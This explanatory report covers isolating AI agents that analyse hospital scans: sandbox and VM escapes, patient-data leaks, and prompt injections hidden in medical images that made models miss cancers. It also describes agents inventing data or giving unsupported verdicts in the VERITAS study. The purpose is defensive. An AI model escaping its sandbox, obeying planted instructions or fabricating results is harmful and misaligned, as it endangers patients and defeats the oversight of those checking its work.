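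An update Anthropic published about a week before this assessment also distinguishes a sandbox's strength from its settings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its own sandbox software to reach outside resources, but it did find configuration errors that models had exploited. Anthropic had relied mainly on each test environment's configuration as a single line of defence. It has since moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and added live monitoring.

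A hospital can check its own configuration with a short program that runs inside the container before the first task. The program should try to change a file in the scan folder, contact an outside address, and exceed the memory limit, and all three attempts should fail. The program should also list the visible folders so that staff can confirm they contain only that task's files. The hospital should repeat the check whenever it changes the software, because an update or a new tool can remove a restriction that was in place before.

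### How much patching helps

Dinaburg's test was much harder on the virtual machine than ordinary imaging work would be, because the model specialised in cybersecurity and Dinaburg told it to escape. It escaped three times by Dinaburg's count. The first two escapes used publicly known flaws, and updating the software closed them. The third combined three previously unknown flaws with one that already had a fix, so an update could have closed only one of the four.

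Installing updates promptly therefore leaves an attacker with only the harder routes. But it depends on every supplier in the chain to pass fixes on. Dinaburg ran an older version of Linux that still received security updates, but some published fixes hadn't reached it. A hospital that keeps old systems for stability could have the same problem without knowing it.

Removing unnecessary parts from a virtual machine also helps. One that only runs Python, for example, doesn't need a display. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reported that Firecracker provided some containment in the tests, although flaws remained. It recommended simpler virtual machines and fast patching.

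In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. That is a reasonable conclusion about a capable agent that is trying to escape. Isolation is still useful for an agent that measures tumours and overwrites a file by mistake. A correctly configured container prevents that mistake, and the agent is very unlikely to escape by accident through a chain of kernel flaws.

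Planted instructions are a more serious test because they could lead a capable model to attack the sandbox. For a hospital that analyses files from outside, a patched microVM with no network is better than a container on a shared server. Having no network also avoids the kind of flaw found in Vercel's filter, which relied on an approved server. Smalley reported that Vercel still needed time to work out a fix.

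The hospital can also limit what is exposed if code escapes the virtual machine. If the host computer holds only the 20 scans for the current task, with no passwords and no connection to the archive, the escaped code can reach little more than it could before. But one unknown flaw could expose every patient's scans if the virtual machine runs on the server that stores them.

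## Data leaks and false results that isolation does not prevent

In the hospital layout for measuring liver tumours, the agent's code has no network connection, but the harness still sends the code's printed output to the language model. If an outside company hosts the model, this output leaves the hospital regardless of the sandbox. A sandbox also can't stop text in a scan from misleading the model or show whether a number in the results came from a real measurement.

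### Patient data in the model's context

Suppose the agent needs the width of a pixel to convert a tumour's diameter to millimetres. It might write:

```python
import pydicom
scan = pydicom.dcmread("/scans/scan_07.dcm")
print(scan)
```

The last line prints the whole header, although printing only `scan.PixelSpacing` would have given the agent the pixel width it needed. The file is in DICOM, the standard format for medical scans. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a study of medical image servers on the public internet, explains that DICOM headers can hold the patient's name, date of birth, record number and detailed clinical notes. The harness adds the printed header to the model's context and sends it to the model's provider.

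Patient data can also reach the model without an attack and without the code breaking any rule. An error message may include a file name that contains the patient's name, and an agent that prints the first rows of a table to learn its layout also prints the first few patients' data. Agents that look at images also send the images to the model. Ultrasound machines often write the patient's name into the image itself, and a whole-slide file may include a photograph of the slide's label.

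Vaidya and colleagues ran NOVA on OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's Azure cloud. This was harmless because their data was public and de-identified, but a hospital using the same set-up would send its patients' data to Microsoft.

The harness could search the output for known names and record numbers before sending it. This would catch many accidental leaks, but it would miss a clinical note that identifies someone by a rare disease and a small town. It is safer to remove the identifying details before the agent's code can read the files.

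### What health-data rules require

In the US, the main rules come from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A cloud company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital counts as a "business associate" and must sign a contract to protect the data. HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't cover de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs, and all parts of a date except the year, as long as it doesn't know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Alternatively, it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

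Deleting the patient's name from a DICOM header isn't enough to anonymise a scan, because the header normally also contains the scan's date and the scanner's serial number. An agent that tracks tumour growth needs to know the time between scans, so the hospital can replace each date with the number of days since the patient's first scan. It can also replace each record number with a random code, and should keep the table that links codes to patients outside the sandbox.

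Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data with names replaced by codes remain personal for a hospital that can identify the patients from its table of names and codes. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The hospital still needs a legal basis for using the data. If the data are also personal for the model's provider, the hospital needs a contract with the provider, and the GDPR restricts transfers outside the European Economic Area.

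The DICOM standard lists header fields to remove or replace, with separate options for text in the picture and for recognisable faces. Software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan. Removing the face from the scan prevents this, but it could also remove tissue needed to study the jaw or sinuses.

### Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid sending data to a model provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. VERITAS (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026), a team of agents that tests medical hypotheses on sets of scans, ran on just one graphics processor with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. It was less accurate with these models than with models from the GPT-5 family, although newer open models may have narrowed the gap.

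Patient data can still reach the wrong person inside the hospital. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes an application for writing medical reports that reused one conversation with the model for every request, so a user could get the model to reveal another patient's report. Kearns fixed this by giving each request a fresh context. The agent's saved logs also contain whatever the code printed, so a hospital needs to protect them as carefully as the scans.

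### Instructions hidden in medical images

A medical image can also carry a prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on four models that accept images. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, microscope and endoscopy images, and skin photographs. In 594 attacks, they put an instruction to overlook the cancer in the prompt, in the image, or in a preceding image. Some of the text was so faint or small that a person would probably not notice it.

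| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues measured attack success rates ranging from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o across four models. They also tested two defences. The first told the model to behave ethically. The second had another copy of the model search the image for malicious content, then either repeat the first answer or give its own. Neither defence worked for three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

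Somewhat newer models had the same weakness. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short surgical videos and eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 45% when the attack was in the text prompt, and to 50% when false text appeared throughout the video. False text that appeared only briefly, at the start or end, had less effect. Asking the models to reason step by step about bleeding helped one resist the attacks but made another worse.

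A doctor may not be able to tell from a model's answer that an attack has happened. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used two kinds of hidden instruction to make the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B leave out a patient's disease. Depending on the kind of instruction, a second model that saw only the answers flagged 1 or 2 of the 50 cases based on hospital letters and 4 or 6 of the 19 based on images. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none. The altered answers were fluent and reassuring despite the omission.

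Hauke and colleagues did much better with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. The second model used this text to flag 45 or 49 of the 50 letter cases and 15 or 18 of the 19 image cases. But when one kind of instruction made the model recommend a particular drug in its answers about letters, the method caught only 7 of 50 cases. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which providers of hosted models don't normally give their customers. This is another reason for a hospital to consider a local model.

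### No medical test of code agents

None of these studies tested an agent that writes code to analyse images. Neither did *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which added misleading passages to text records and mostly asked teams of medical agents multiple-choice questions. Outside medicine, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 15 of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents. Across all scenarios, between 0.5% and 8.5% of injection attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

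A code agent may be harder to mislead in some ways. If its code counts nuclei with HoVer-Net, the language model receives only the count, and HoVer-Net can't follow instructions written in the image because it isn't a language model. Such instructions can reach the language model when the code prints a header or a report, or when the model is given the image itself, as in many of the newer agents. But besides giving a wrong answer, a misled code agent can write a program that changes every result in the folder.

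Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the text that reaches the model. A tool for reading headers could return only the fields that the analysis needs, as numbers or as words from a fixed list, such as "CT" or "MRI". This would keep the patient's name out of the model's context, along with the free-text fields, where an attacker could most easily plant an instruction.

### What limited access leaves open

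Limiting an agent's access works well against some attack goals and poorly against others. Kearns compared two versions of the report application in 500 attack trials with five models. The original version had one agent with access to every tool. The new version split the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. Some attacks were in the free-text fields of a patient's record, and others in the descriptions attached to stored X-rays.

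Attacks with a goal outside the report, such as revealing data or misusing a tool, succeeded in 21.7% of trials with the original version and 2.5% with the new one. In six trials, the model followed the planted instruction and tried to call a forbidden tool, but the software blocked the call.

Attacks that tried to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis were much harder to stop. Their success rate fell only from 58.8% to 40.0%, and for those in the free-text fields it hardly changed, from 76.7% to 73.3%. The agent has to read the patient's record and write a diagnosis to do its job, so access limits can't block these steps. Kearns therefore recommends checking clinical results by a method that doesn't rely on the language model.

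The agents in this experiment called fixed tools and didn't write code, but sandboxed agents that write code have the same weakness. A sandbox can stop a misled agent from uploading the scans, but not from saving a false tumour size in the results folder, where the agent is supposed to write.

### How VERITAS keeps a record of each analysis

An agent can also produce false results when nobody has misled it. SlideQuest scores only the final answer file, so it does not penalize an agent for inventing data along the way, as NOVA sometimes did. VERITAS instead saves the intermediate work and checks part of it automatically.

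VERITAS starts with a hypothesis, such as that people with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart, have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat:

Ejection fraction = (full volume − volume after contraction) / full volume × 100

Three agents, with the roles of lead investigator, imaging specialist and statistician, agree on a plan that specifies the patients, the structures to outline and the statistical test. A trained segmentation network then outlines the heart chamber in each scan. Next, the statistician writes Python code to calculate the ejection fractions and compare the groups. The agents discuss the result and answer "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". In a published run with 30 patients in each group, the average ejection fraction was 18.6% for the people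 with the disease and 61.2% for the healthy people, so the agents answered "yes".

The agents in VERITAS don't open the scan files themselves. Their code gets its data from a small set of functions that list the patients, return each patient's details and masks, and calculate volumes. The prompt forbids the agents to search the file system for data, and automatic checks look for code that does this or makes up measurements. The system saves the outputs of each stage, including the plan, the segmentation request, the code, the statistics, the charts and the agents' discussions.

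A separate program labels the evidence using the p-value and the study's power, which is the chance that a study of this size would detect an effect large enough to matter. The agents don't see the label.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the predicted direction |
| Refuted | p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the opposite direction, or p is at least 0.05 and power is at least 0.80 |
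| Underpowered | p is at least 0.05 and power is below 0.80 |
| Invalid | The data can't test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed |

For example, one hypothesis test compared 13 brain tumours that had a certain genetic change with 86 that didn't. Its statistical power was only 0.38, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

### How accurate VERITAS was

Stoffl and colleagues tested VERITAS on 64 hypotheses, half about heart MRI and half about brain-tumour MRI. They ran each one ten times with hosted models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini) and ten times with local ones. The accuracy figures leave out five hypotheses that couldn't be tested with the data.

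| Measure | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, by majority vote over ten runs | 81.4% | 71.2% |
| Correct verdicts in single runs, counting failed runs as wrong | 75.6% | 58.8% |
| Runs that reported all four core statistics | 86.6% | 77.3% |
| Analyses with code that made up data | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| "Yes" verdicts that the run's own statistics didn't support | 20.0% | 7.2% |

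In single runs, a much simpler agent did about as well as VERITAS. It used GPT-5.2 with the same data functions and up to three rounds of code, and gave the correct verdict 76.6% of the time. With failed runs counted as wrong, VERITAS scored 74.0% on the brain-tumour hypotheses and the simple agent scored 53.9%. On the heart hypotheses, VERITAS scored 77.2% and the simple agent 96.6%. VERITAS lost points partly because it often answered "inconclusive" when the data contradicted a hypothesis.

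Stoffl and colleagues describe the statistics as verifiable in 86.6% of runs, meaning that those runs reported the test type, sample sizes, effect size and p-value. A reader can use these details to check a result, but a run could report all four incorrectly.

Surprisingly, the hosted models gave more unsupported "yes" verdicts than the local ones. Stoffl and colleagues attribute this to the hosted models completing more of the difficult analyses. Many of these verdicts may also have been correct. For five brain-tumour hypotheses, the hosted models' most common verdict was a correct "yes", while their most common evidence label was "invalid". The answers may have come from published research, which would not help with the new questions that studies are run to answer.

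Code that made up data was more common in VERITAS than in any of the simpler systems, where the rate was at most 2.2%. Stoffl and colleagues suggest this was because VERITAS attempted harder analyses that the others cut short. Saving every step didn't stop the agents from making up data, but it did make the made-up data easier to find.

### What the checks catch

Provenance is the record of where a result came from. In VERITAS, a reader can trace an average ejection fraction back through the code to each patient's masks. If the code instead draws volumes from a random-number generator, they can't be traced to any scan, and the provenance check can reject the analysis. The check allows some uses of random numbers, such as resampling real patients to estimate uncertainty.

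Other checks look for impossible statistics, such as a p-value of 1.3, a confidence interval that doesn't contain its own estimate, or a total of 58 patients for two groups of 30. They also test whether the direction of the effect matches the group averages and whether the verdict matches the statistics.

These checks stopped many bad analyses. With the local models, 14.9% of runs that reached the statistical stage failed there, and made-up data accounted for 8.8%. With the hosted models, 4.3% failed, mostly because the results file was incomplete or in the wrong format.

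Checks on the text of the code can also miss invented data or raise false alarms. An agent could type plausible volumes directly into a list, which a check for random-number generation would miss. One scan flagged 15.0% of the hosted models' analyses for hard-coding a significance value of 0.05, which many legitimate programs do to set their threshold.

For a stronger check than inspecting the code, the harness could recompute each volume from the saved mask and compare it with the agent's table. This would catch an invented volume however the agent had produced it, as long as the agent couldn't change the masks.

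### Errors with complete records

A wrong mask can pass all of these checks. Suppose a patient's heart chamber holds 150 ml when full and 60 ml after contraction, for an ejection fraction of 60%. The network outlines the full chamber correctly but includes 30 ml of muscle in the mask of the contracted chamber, so its volume is measured as 90 ml. The calculated ejection fraction is then (150 − 90) / 150, or 40%, which would make a healthy heart look weak. The mask exists, the code uses it correctly, and 40% is a plausible value. Recalculating the volume from the same mask would give the same wrong result.

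VERITAS cannot detect this. It instructs its imaging specialist to assume the segmentations are adequate, because new scans have no reference masks. Asking the agent to inspect the masks would help only with obvious mistakes, since newer coding agents judged changes to their own masks poorly.

Stoffl and colleagues replaced the network's masks with experts' masks. The share of correct evidence labels unexpectedly fell from 63.4% to 46.9%, perhaps because the agents' code had trouble with the different file format, so the test can't show how much the segmentation errors mattered. They probably mattered little for comparisons like 18.6% with 61.2%, where the groups are so far apart that a few bad masks wouldn't change the conclusion. They matter more to a doctor who needs one patient's ejection fraction, because a single bad mask can make that value wrong.

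An unsuitable statistical method can also give a wrong answer without any sign of error in the record. One hypothesis was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have a larger region that takes up contrast dye. The data strongly support this, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. In four runs, the agents adjusted for the tumour's grade and got a p-value of 0.59, so they answered no. But tumours without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and those tumours take up the most dye, so adjusting for grade removed most of the difference the agents were testing for.

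The code matched the plan in these runs, so the checks found nothing wrong. Someone with the right knowledge and the time to read the saved plan can spot the adjustment and repeat the analysis without it, but even an expert can misjudge an analysis, as happened in *BIABench*.

### Testing a conclusion on shuffled data

Another way to test a conclusion is to remove the real pattern from the data and see whether the agent still finds one. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, did this with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 data tables, each with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled every column separately, which breaks any link between columns, such as treatment and outcome. The agent analysed the original and the shuffled data 100 times each, answering each time with a number from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

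A "yes" passed if the average answer on the original data was reliably above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on shuffled data. Five datasets passed and six failed, but in five of the six failures the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side. In the sixth, the average leaned towards "yes" at 55.8, but the answers on the original and shuffled data overlapped too much. Rewolinski and colleagues also found that the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

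A laboratory could do the same with images by shuffling the diagnoses among the scans. An agent that invents data to fit the hypothesis, or repeats what it knows from published research, would probably still confirm the hypothesis. The method is slow. VERITAS took about 3.6 minutes to test a simple heart hypothesis with local models, so 200 consecutive runs would take about 12 hours.

Shuffling also wouldn't reveal that a segmentation network makes more mistakes in one group of patients. If the network counts muscle as part of the chamber mainly in people with thick heart walls, their ejection fractions will look too low. This false difference would appear in the original data and vanish after shuffling, just as a real one would. A specialist has to outline the chamber in a random sample of scans from each group and compare the volumes with the network's to find this error.
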